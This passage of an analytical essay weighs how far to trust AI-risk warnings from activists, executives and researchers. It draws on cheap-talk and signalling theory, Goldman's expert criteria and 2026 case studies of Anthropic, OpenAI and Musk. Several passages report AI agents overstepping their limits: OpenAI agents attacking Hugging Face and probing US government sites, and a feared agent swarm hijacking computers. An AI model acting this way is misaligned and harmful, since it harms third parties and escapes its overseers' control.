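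None of these studies randomises whether people hear the same warning about superintelligence from an executive, an academic or a protester. Without such a test, claims that the public trusts activists more or less than companies on this question are mostly guesses.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Timnit Gebru and others think that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this accusation into two steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment in AI, and the extra hype must then distract from present harms. The first step may get the cause wrong, because the success of ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. The accusation is more plausible where technology executives resist regulation and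 offer to regulate themselves instead, but its proponents would still have to show that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation on individuals in three experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, with one group each, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

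Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

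One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi are right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title is firmer than these mixed results support.

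Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of campaigning, and rating scales let people report high concern about every risk. Legislators and funders have to choose, because an hour or a dollar spent on superintelligence can't be spent on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against a simple theory that warnings of extinction distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing for these institutional effects would mean following budgets, hearings and bills over time.

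Campaigners have a selfish reason to keep talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. A cynical publicist who wanted a mass movement against AI would therefore have started with jobs. Most of the pause campaigns started with extinction, which is modest evidence that their founders were saying what worried them.

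## Theory of when to believe an interested speaker

Economists and philosophers have worked out when people should believe a speaker who has something to gain and knows more than they do. Much depends on whether the listener can check the claim. The experiments on sponsorship mostly measured whom people actually believe.

### When a motive matters

A bad motive doesn't make an argument bad. Suppose a company secretly pays a lobbyist to argue that its competitors should slow down. The lobbyist says that AI companies plan to hand most of their research to AI systems, and that nobody can reliably check research that advances faster than people can read it. He concludes that the companies should slow down until somebody can. A listener can look up the companies' plans, ask researchers how they check such work, and consider whether the conclusion follows. If a reporter later exposes the payment,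 that doesn't change whether the premises are true. Dismissing the argument because of the payment would be the genetic fallacy.

Now suppose the same lobbyist says, "I've talked to the managers, and they privately expect to lose control." He has given no reasons to examine, so the listener has only his word. The payment gives him a motive to invent the conversation, so anyone who learns he was paid should be less confident that it took place.

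In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a case in which a fact about a speaker is a good reason to stop relying on his word. A listener resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a man describe the make and colour of each passing car, and has some reason to believe him. The listener then looks up and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions might still be right by luck, but the man's word no longer gives the listener reason to believe them.

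A speaker's motive to lie can remove the support their word gave to a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If a listener put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before hearing a paid warning, and then decides to ignore the warning, their estimate should return to 10%, not drop to zero. People who expose a campaign's sponsor often write as if they had shown that the danger is imaginary.

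Most arguments about AI mix reasoning with statements that the listener has to take on trust, such as the result of an unpublished safety test. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. The speaker's motives matter for the esoteric statements, but the listener can judge the exoteric ones, and often the logic, without knowing who is speaking.

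### How much a free statement can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that brings the speaker no direct penalty, whether it is true or false. Most public warnings about AI are close to cheap talk, and so are most reassurances. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. It proves that when the two want different things, the sender will at best give a vague report. He divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

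*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) includes a version of the model simple enough to work out with numbers. Suppose the danger from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the adviser always wants them somewhat stronger. If the listener took the adviser's figures at face value, the adviser would inflate them, so the listener can't trust exact figures. The adviser can credibly give a broad range instead, provided that each possible range is wider than the one below it by four times the gap between the levels of precaution the two want.

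| How much stronger the adviser wants precautions to be | Ranges the adviser can believably report |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Any exact figure |
| 5 points | 0 to 13, 13 to 47, 47 to 100 |
| 10 points | 0 to 30, 30 to 100 |
| 25 points or more | None |

With a gap of 10 points, the adviser can say only "low" or "high". The listener responds to "low" with precautions of 15 and to "high" with precautions of 65, the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 30 and 30 to 100. If the true danger is 30, the adviser wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He does better by honestly saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30.

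The ranges are also uneven. When an adviser leans towards alarm, "low" means the danger is between 0 and 30, while "high" means it could be anywhere from 30 to 100. A campaigner who concedes that a risk is small therefore conveys more than one who says that a risk is large. A company that wants weak precautions conveys more when it admits danger than when it offers reassurance. This gives listeners a reason to trust people who speak against their own interest, and participants in the experiments tended to do so.

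If a speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, listeners learn nothing about the facts from what she says. A campaigner who would lose her job if she decided a pause was unnecessary may be close to this position, as may an executive whose company would go bankrupt if it stopped training new models. Talk also becomes worthless when listeners ignore all of it, because speakers then have no reason to choose their words carefully, and so listeners are right to ignore them. Wolitzky calls this outcome babbling, and it is possible in every cheap-talk model, even when both sides want the same thing. Cynicism about all AI warnings could therefore sustain itself.

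Biased speakers can still make honest comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either. The buyer knows the seller will praise both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the buyer also benefits. Similarly, a campaigner who always wants more alarm might give an honest answer about whether cyberattacks or engineered viruses are the more urgent danger. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because even a slight preference for one product could determine what the seller says, and a charity that raises money only for work on viruses would have a stronger preference than that.

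### Acts that cost something

A costly signal is an act that would be worthwhile for a sincere speaker but not for an insincere one. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell two kinds of applicant apart. One kind produces work worth 1 and the other produces work worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

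Meeting the education requirement raises an applicant's wage by 1. Less productive applicants won't meet a requirement of more than 1 unit, because it would cost them more than they gain. More productive applicants will meet any requirement below 2 units, because each unit costs them half as much. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

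For a public warning, the corresponding condition has two parts:

- the act must cost an insincere speaker more than that speaker would gain from being believed
- the act must not cost a sincere speaker more than that speaker would gain from being believed

A sincere speaker's gains from speaking out can include a lower chance of catastrophe and an easier conscience. Suppose resigning from an AI company costs an employee $500,000 in shares. Someone who only wants attention, and expects to earn $200,000 from it, will stay, but someone who would pay $1 million to raise the alarm will leave. A resignation is then good evidence of sincerity. If book deals and speaking fees for former insiders rose to $600,000, the attention-seeker would resign too, and a resignation would no longer distinguish the two.

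The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide on its own. Giving $10 million to a campaign may affect a billionaire's life less than working for two years without pay affects an activist's. Spence also observed that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, an employee who quietly resigns out of conscience provides evidence at least as good as one who resigns for effect, and probably better, since she expects less attention in return.

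Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to send, from what he called indices, such as age, which they cannot change. A speaker's old writings resemble an index, because someone who wants to look as if they have always worried about AI can resign today but cannot go back and publish an essay in 2010.

#### A worked example

An example with numbers shows the difference between free and costly acts. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there are 100 sincere speakers and 100 insincere ones, so the odds of sincerity start out even. Eighty of the sincere speakers and 60 of the insincere ones give a free public warning. Twenty of the sincere speakers and two of the insincere ones give up valuable shares.

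| What the speaker does | Sincere speakers | Insincere speakers | Chance that the speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a free warning | 80 | 60 | 80 out of 140, or 57% |
| Gives up valuable shares | 20 | 2 | 20 out of 22, or 91% |
| Keeps the shares | 80 | 98 | 80 out of 178, or 45% |

The free warning barely changes the estimate because insincere people give it nearly as often as sincere ones. Giving up shares is rare in both groups, but sincere speakers do it ten times as often, and only this ratio matters. A listener multiplies the starting odds by it, so even odds become 10 to 1, or a 91% chance that the speaker is sincere.

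Not selling the shares is only weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere people keep theirs too. It isn't evidence at all in the case of students and others who never had any.

The result depends heavily on how many insincere people gave up their shares. If there were ten instead of two, the chance of sincerity would fall from 91% to 67%. Anyone who calls a resignation a publicity stunt is in effect arguing that this number is larger than it looks, and could support the charge by showing what the person gained from resigning. A more suspicious listener, who starts by assuming that only 20% of speakers are sincere, would reach 25% after the free warning and 71% after the sacrifice. Jacob Coxon's reported loss of his unvested Anthropic shares is evidence of this kind, if documents confirm it.

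### Sincere and mistaken

The 91% is the chance that the speaker believes the warning, not the chance that the warning is true. Sincerity makes a claim more likely to be true only if people who sincerely make such claims tend to be right. There are two general reasons why a whole group of sincere people might be wrong.

Self-selection can mislead a listener even when every speaker is sincere. Suppose that the true chance of catastrophe is 5% and that 1,000 researchers make honest estimates, some too high and some too low, that average 5%. The 50 with the highest estimates, all above 20%, are the most likely to join campaign groups, while the 50 with the lowest are the most likely to join companies that build AI as fast as they can. A reporter who visits the campaign groups will meet sincere experts who agree that the risk is more than four times the true figure, but at the companies the reporter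 will meet equally sincere experts who think there is almost nothing to worry about.

Costly signals can make this worse, because they measure how strongly people believe something, not how good their reasons are. A researcher who thinks extinction is 90% likely will give up a fortune more readily than a colleague who thinks it is 5% likely. The people who make the largest sacrifices will therefore tend to have extreme views, whether or not those views are correct. Self-selection makes agreement within a campaign group or a company weak evidence that its members are right, but it doesn't show that the worried are wrong, since some may be worried because they know more.

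The other reason is that many people can share the same error. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman, Dawn, who judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says that one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. A bystander should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all used the same method, and when it fails for one of them it fails for all of them.

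People who infer the danger of AI from the same few books, or its safety from the same record of past technologies, may all make the same mistake, even if they are all intelligent, honest and careful.

### How a novice can judge experts

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a voter who knows little should be persuaded by a speaker who could be lying. In their model, if the speaker is under no outside pressure, the voter should be persuaded only if she thinks that the speaker might know something useful and that the chance they both want the same thing is above one half (summarised in Lupia 2004, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*).

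Outside pressure can substitute for this trust. The pressure can come from a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, or something the speaker visibly gives up by speaking. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers cross-examine them and perjury is a crime. An AI researcher who testifies to a legislature under oath faces similar pressure, but one who makes the same claim on a podcast usually doesn't.

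A persuaded voter chooses well only if she is right about the speaker's knowledge and interests. Nearly all campaigners, executives and voters want humanity to survive, but they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. An executive collects a large part of the profit if a gamble on a powerful system succeeds, and shares the loss with everyone else if it fails. A campaigner who has devoted her life to preventing extinction may care too little about patients whom faster medical research would have saved.

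Lupia recommends making it easier to "follow the money", because voters who lack the details of a proposal can compensate by knowing who backs it. His example is a Californian election with five competing measures on insurance reform, where campaigns spent more than $80 million. He compared well-informed voters with voters who knew little about the measures but knew about endorsements, and concluded that people can choose competently without the details. A biased sponsor is useful to such voters if they know which way the sponsor leans.

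#### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and suggests looking at:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including the institutions that award their qualifications
- their interests and biases
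- their track records

Someone who can't follow the details of a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are.

Interests are often easier for outsiders to discover. When only one of two experts has a reason to lie, and the novice knows nothing else about them, Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust the other. His example is the funding effect in drug research. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to see. Researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they all depend on the same funding. AI safety researchers could have this bias, and so could engineers whose salaries depend on the AI boom.

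Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone standing there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. A novice can therefore recognise an expert by repeated successes without learning how the expert achieved them.

#### Whether agreement counts

The number of experts on each side means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. If she accepts a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, the odds quadruple and the chance rises to 80%. If a second, equally good expert independently accepts it too, the odds quadruple again and the chance rises to 94%. But if the second expert copies the first nine times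 out of ten, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement leaves the chance at 80%.

Barnett compares the copying expert to a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam, so that two matching answers count as one. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected, in a paper that Barnett discusses, that this depends on how the student copied. If he first checked the answer, or made sure that his classmate was good at logic, his agreement adds something. Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing if an outsider who had learned the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

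That test works well for pause letters. The staff of a group campaigning for a pause will predictably sign a letter demanding one, so their signatures add almost no evidence that a pause is needed. A signature from someone expected to refuse is much stronger evidence.

Philosophers disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how the experts formed their views. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share teachers or other influences. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

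For AI, partial dependence is the more reasonable starting assumption. Many safety researchers share funders and vocabulary, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map shows, and many people in the industry have similar investments. But signatories of the employees' letter of July 2026 gave such different reasons for signing in their comments that they can't all have copied one another.

#### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's kinds of evidence are relevant but denies that novices can use them in the disputes where they most need help. People who deny climate change can also point to fluent debaters, distinguished scientists, and prizes from institutions of their own. They explain away the scientific consensus as groupthink, dispute the temperature record, and accuse climate scientists of chasing grants. To judge these objections,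 a novice would need to know, for example, how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another's work, and that takes expertise in the field.

According to Levy, both sides already use the criteria, but each relies on institutions and people it trusts to apply them. The criteria build on trust that people already have, so they do little for someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. He adds that if track records were easy to judge, the dispute would already be over.

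Levy is largely right when the question is whether AI is dangerous, since no checklist will let a novice decide whether alignment research will succeed in time. But many disputes about pause campaigns concern payments, dates and public statements, and a novice can compare what a charity tells its donors with what it tells a parliament without technical training. Criteria can expose fakes and hired speakers, and can show when a sincere speaker claims more than she is in a position to know.

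### Eight criteria and how to game them

The theory suggests eight things to ask about anyone who warns about AI or dismisses the warnings. Each is open to manipulation.

| Criterion | Question | How a speaker can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed funding | Does the speaker name the main sources of money without being asked? | Name an intermediary instead of the original donor |
| Stake and its direction | Would the speaker gain or lose if people acted on the claim? | Advertise a small loss and keep quiet about a larger gain |
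| Cost borne | What has the speaker given up that an insincere person would have kept? | Give up something of little personal value, or earn it back through fame |
| Consistency | Did the speaker say the same thing years ago, and does the speaker say it to every audience? | Delete old statements and repeat one script everywhere |
| Checkable claims | Could an outsider test what the speaker says? | Surround the crucial claim with trivial facts that are easy to confirm |
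| Past predictions | How many of the speaker's specific, dated predictions came true? | Make many predictions and publicise the successes |
| Independent agreement | Do people with different training, funders and interests agree, for different reasons? | Fund several groups, or collect signatures from people who rely on one source |
| What would change the speaker's mind | Has the speaker named a result that would count against the claim? | Name a condition that nobody can meet, or change it later |

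Funding, stake, cost and consistency are mainly evidence of whether a speaker believes the claim, while the other criteria are better evidence of whether the claim is true. A speaker can do very well on one group and badly on the other. Combining the marks into a single score would hide that difference, which is what a listener most needs to know.

Consistency over time is hard to interpret, because a speaker who never changes her mind may be ignoring evidence. A change of view is a good sign if the speaker explains it, but it needs a closer look if it coincides with a new employer. Differences in what a speaker tells different audiences are easier to interpret, especially when one audience can punish lies. A company that misleads investors in a share prospectus risks lawsuits, so its prospectus is usually a better guide to what its executives expect than their interviews.

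When claims can be checked, listeners can also learn from silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. In those models, a listener who knows the speaker has the information can treat silence as a bad sign. If a company publishes nine of the ten safety tests it is known to have run, people have good reason to worry about the tenth. The same applies to a campaign group that commissions a poll and releases only some of the answers.

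A speaker's past predictions are of limited help in judging a warning of extinction, since nobody would be alive to record that such a warning had come true. Listeners have to rely on nearer predictions, such as when AI systems will be able to do a certain job or whether they will resist being shut down. Accuracy on these gives some reason to trust the speaker, but someone may forecast AI's abilities correctly and still be wrong about what such systems would do to humanity.

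### Three invented speakers

The criteria are easier to judge in use, and invented cases make it possible to fix all the facts in advance.

The first example is a hypothetical researcher who resigns from an AI company. She alleges that managers ignored a failed safety test, and she predicts that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Her contract shows that she gave up $1 million in shares by leaving. She made the same prediction in a student essay six years ago. She has published 12 dated forecasts about AI's abilities, and eight came true. However, the experts who endorse her prediction all studied with the same professor, she can't name anything that would change her mind, and she won't disclose who pays her publicist.

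She is very probably sincere, because the loss was real and she wrote the essay before she had the job or a publicist. She should still say who is paying. Her allegation about the safety test deserves serious attention, since she was in a position to know and the company could refute it by publishing the record. Her prediction of extinction deserves much less, because she already held that view before she worked inside a company, her supporters' agreement was predictable, and her successful forecasts were about a different question. A journalist who reported the allegation and the prediction as equally well supported would mislead readers.

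The charity in the second case campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It states on its website that 90% of its income comes from one donor, whose shares in a chip maker would lose value under a ban. It publishes its polls with every question and answer. It promises to drop its demand if two independent laboratories can reliably predict how new models will behave in a set of agreed tests. But it tells supporters in fundraising emails that extinction is certain without a ban, while in written evidence to a parliament it puts the chance at one in ten.

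The donor's dominance is no reason to suspect a hidden commercial motive, because the donor would lose money if the campaign succeeded. The conflicting figures, however, are a problem. One in ten is probably closer to what the staff believe, since members of parliament can question them about it. Readers should treat the emails as advertising. The charity's promise counts in its favour if the tests are achievable. Readers can judge its polls by their wording, without trusting the charity.

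The third speaker is the chief executive of a large AI company, who warns of catastrophe and asks the government to require a licence for advanced AI. The company could easily afford the licence, but most of its smaller competitors could not. In its prospectus, the company tells investors to expect new models on the usual schedule. It has also published tests showing that its own model helps novices plan cyberattacks, and two universities have repeated the tests with the same results.

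The executive's warning is close to cheap talk, since an executive who didn't believe in the danger would have the same reason to ask for the licence. The prospectus suggests that the company doesn't plan to slow down on its own. Neither fact shows that licensing is a bad policy, and a legislator would have to judge it by its likely effects. The cyberattack tests are believable whatever the company's motives, because outsiders repeated them and the results could put customers off.

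The company could make its warning more credible by agreeing to a penalty for ignoring it. For example, it could sign a contract to pay $5 billion to a public fund if it trained a more powerful model before passing an independent safety test. A company that meant to wait would expect to pay nothing, while one that meant to carry on would refuse to sign unless training the model before passing the test was worth more than $5 billion to it.

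## What AI companies say about slowing down and what they do

Since September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have all spoken in favour of slowing AI development, while their companies continue to build AI. People have long suspected AI executives of wanting rules for commercial reasons, since well before these statements, and the suspicion draws on an older idea in economics.

### Baptists, bootleggers and advertisers

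In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for a day each week. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons while accepting the bootleggers' help.

The Baptists mean what they say, and neither group has to lie or conspire with the other. But Baptists want the law to make people drink less, while bootleggers only want it to reduce the number of legal sellers, and would hate it if the police enforced it against everyone. The details of a rule are therefore better evidence of whose interests shaped it than the speeches in its favour.

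Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast safety activists as the Baptists, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source models. Andrew Ng's and David Sacks's accusations of regulatory capture are about the bootleggers. Andreessen also counted people with paid jobs in AI safety as bootleggers, but they fit the model less well, since most of them would keep their salaries whether or not a law passed. He invests in start-ups that strict rules could burden, so he also has a financial interest in people accepting his argument.

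A rival theory is that talk of danger is advertising for a powerful product. Some people applied this theory to Jacob Coxon's resignation. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's boasts in an alarmed tone. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk partly as "a positioning statement". The essay uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, and that phrase could also serve as advertising.

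The cartel and hype theories don't fit together well. A company that wants a cartel needs a law, but a law might limit what a company can sell, so one that wants hype is better off without it. Either motive would also lead a company to act differently than sincere worry would.

| | A company seeking capture | A company advertising | A company that is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws it supports | Those that burden smaller or later rivals most | None that would restrict its sales | Those that bind it at least as tightly as its rivals |
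| What it does alone | Nothing that narrows its lead | Releases products on schedule | Accepts some losses, mostly where rivals can't exploit them |
| When it warns | When lawmakers are drafting rules | Before launches and share sales | When new evidence of danger appears |
| What it discloses about its own failures | Little | Its models' power, but not their defects | Most of them |

Sincere worry is the hardest of the three to refute because it fits almost any conduct. Even an executive who is racing his rivals may be doing so out of fear that they are reckless. The most useful evidence is therefore what a company does when caution wouldn't put it far behind its rivals, and which rules it supports when they would apply to itself.

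### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter that he signed. xAI had no model at that point. It released its first, Grok, in November, after the six-month pause would have ended, and the pause would not have covered Grok because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have held back OpenAI without delaying xAI, which gave Musk as clear a competitive motive as anyone in this dispute has had.

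Private emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, first filed in 2024, suggest that his worry about AI was sincere, even though he had a motive to pretend. In 2016 he told OpenAI's other founders that DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He was writing to colleagues at a nonprofit he was funding, not to the public.

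Later emails are less flattering to OpenAI's founders. In 2017 they discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and OpenAI says Elon Musk demanded majority ownership and the post of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the proposed terms could give him absolute control of human-level AI. In 2018 Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and he left when the others refused.

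The emails predate the pause letter by several years. They are consistent with Musk fearing powerful AI most when somebody else controls it, which would give him reason both to slow his rivals and to build his own. He later said he had expected the letter to be futile but wanted to put his view on record. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that could have applied to xAI, which someone motivated only by profit would have had no reason to do. His signature is still very weak evidence that a pause was needed, because his long-standing fear and his new company could both explain it.

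### The promise Anthropic withdrew

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a conditional promise to pause. The policy set levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

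On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. It said that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness, and that some safeguards for later levels, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company.

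The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces fixed conditions with public goals and requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation to Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

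The old promise seems to have placed little burden on Anthropic. It led the company to add safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost. The company then rewrote the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and so before the promise could become burdensome. The blogger Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

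Anthropic announced the change openly, and had always said it would revise the policy. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what the company will do, so Anthropic's later voluntary promises deserve less weight.

Ordinary fear of losing a race explains the episode better than regulatory capture or advertising does. A company hoping for a cartel would have kept a strict standard and pressed the government to impose it on everyone, and a company that made the promise as advertising would have kept it. Part of the promise survived. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Time reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

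### The calls for a slowdown in September

By September 2026 both conditions were arguably true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

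He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each company, with about as much access as its employees
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones

Anthropic itself promised only the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo observed, this was milder than Jacob Coxon's suggestion four days earlier that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei also thought the 2023 call for a pause had "made little sense", because models then were too primitive to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

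The essay's date does not help in choosing among the theories, because it came soon after new evidence of danger and about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Its content counts against the advertising theory, because Amodei admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and companies that buy AI agents do not want ones that attack strangers' computers.

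The capture theory is more plausible. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was the leader. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But Karpf also reported that Sam Altman and Musk had responded favourably, and companies that trail have little reason to welcome a plan that keeps them behind. All three companies might still gain at the expense of smaller firms and open-source developers, as in the cartel Andreessen described.

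#### What Anthropic did next

In October Anthropic gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and in November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that it had relied on redacted material. This is better than having only the company's word, but the public still has to trust METR.

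Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Publishing them gave rivals a little information but had few other drawbacks for Anthropic.

#### What OpenAI did next

Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He conceded in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that shifting attention to safety would have a downside, but said it would be worth it. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he later said pacing did not mean stopping.

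OpenAI had a commercial reason to like the idea of a pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training a model and serving customers can use the same chips, so a pause in training costs a company less during a shortage.

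About two weeks later, OpenAI did pause training, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It had also halted development in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

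The shortage may have made these halts easier, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved, since it could have moved the chips quietly. Embarrassment, pressure from lawmakers and real concern probably all played a part. How much OpenAI gave up depends on how long the halts lasted, and it gave no end date when it announced the second one.

### The flotation and the statement against Anthropic

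Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. There is only a weak case that the company talks about danger to advertise itself, even during this sale, when advertising should have helped. Investors could look at its revenue and profits, and Amodei had worked on AI risk since 2016, before Anthropic existed. The shares also fell below the offer price within days.

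A better version of the theory is that Anthropic advertises its carefulness. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that he has seen a similar effect with customers. He calls this a "race to the top". By his account, a reputation for safety brings in talent and sometimes sales. A company could therefore adopt a practice that costs less than the reputation earns out of either sincere concern or commercial interest, so such practices are not evidence of either motive.

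On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its withdrawn promise to pause. Within a week, CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatories, including safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

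The statement counts against the view that safety charities are Anthropic's Baptists, since an ally would be unlikely to attack the company on the eve of its share sale. But Anthropic's rivals stood to gain, and the director of CAIS, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to one of them, xAI, in 2023, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. That connection is a reason to check the accusations, and two are easy to confirm. Anthropic did withdraw the promise, and it does build frontier models while warning about them. Whether this makes it unsafe is a matter of judgement, and the signatories, who hold very different views of AI, may disagree about it.

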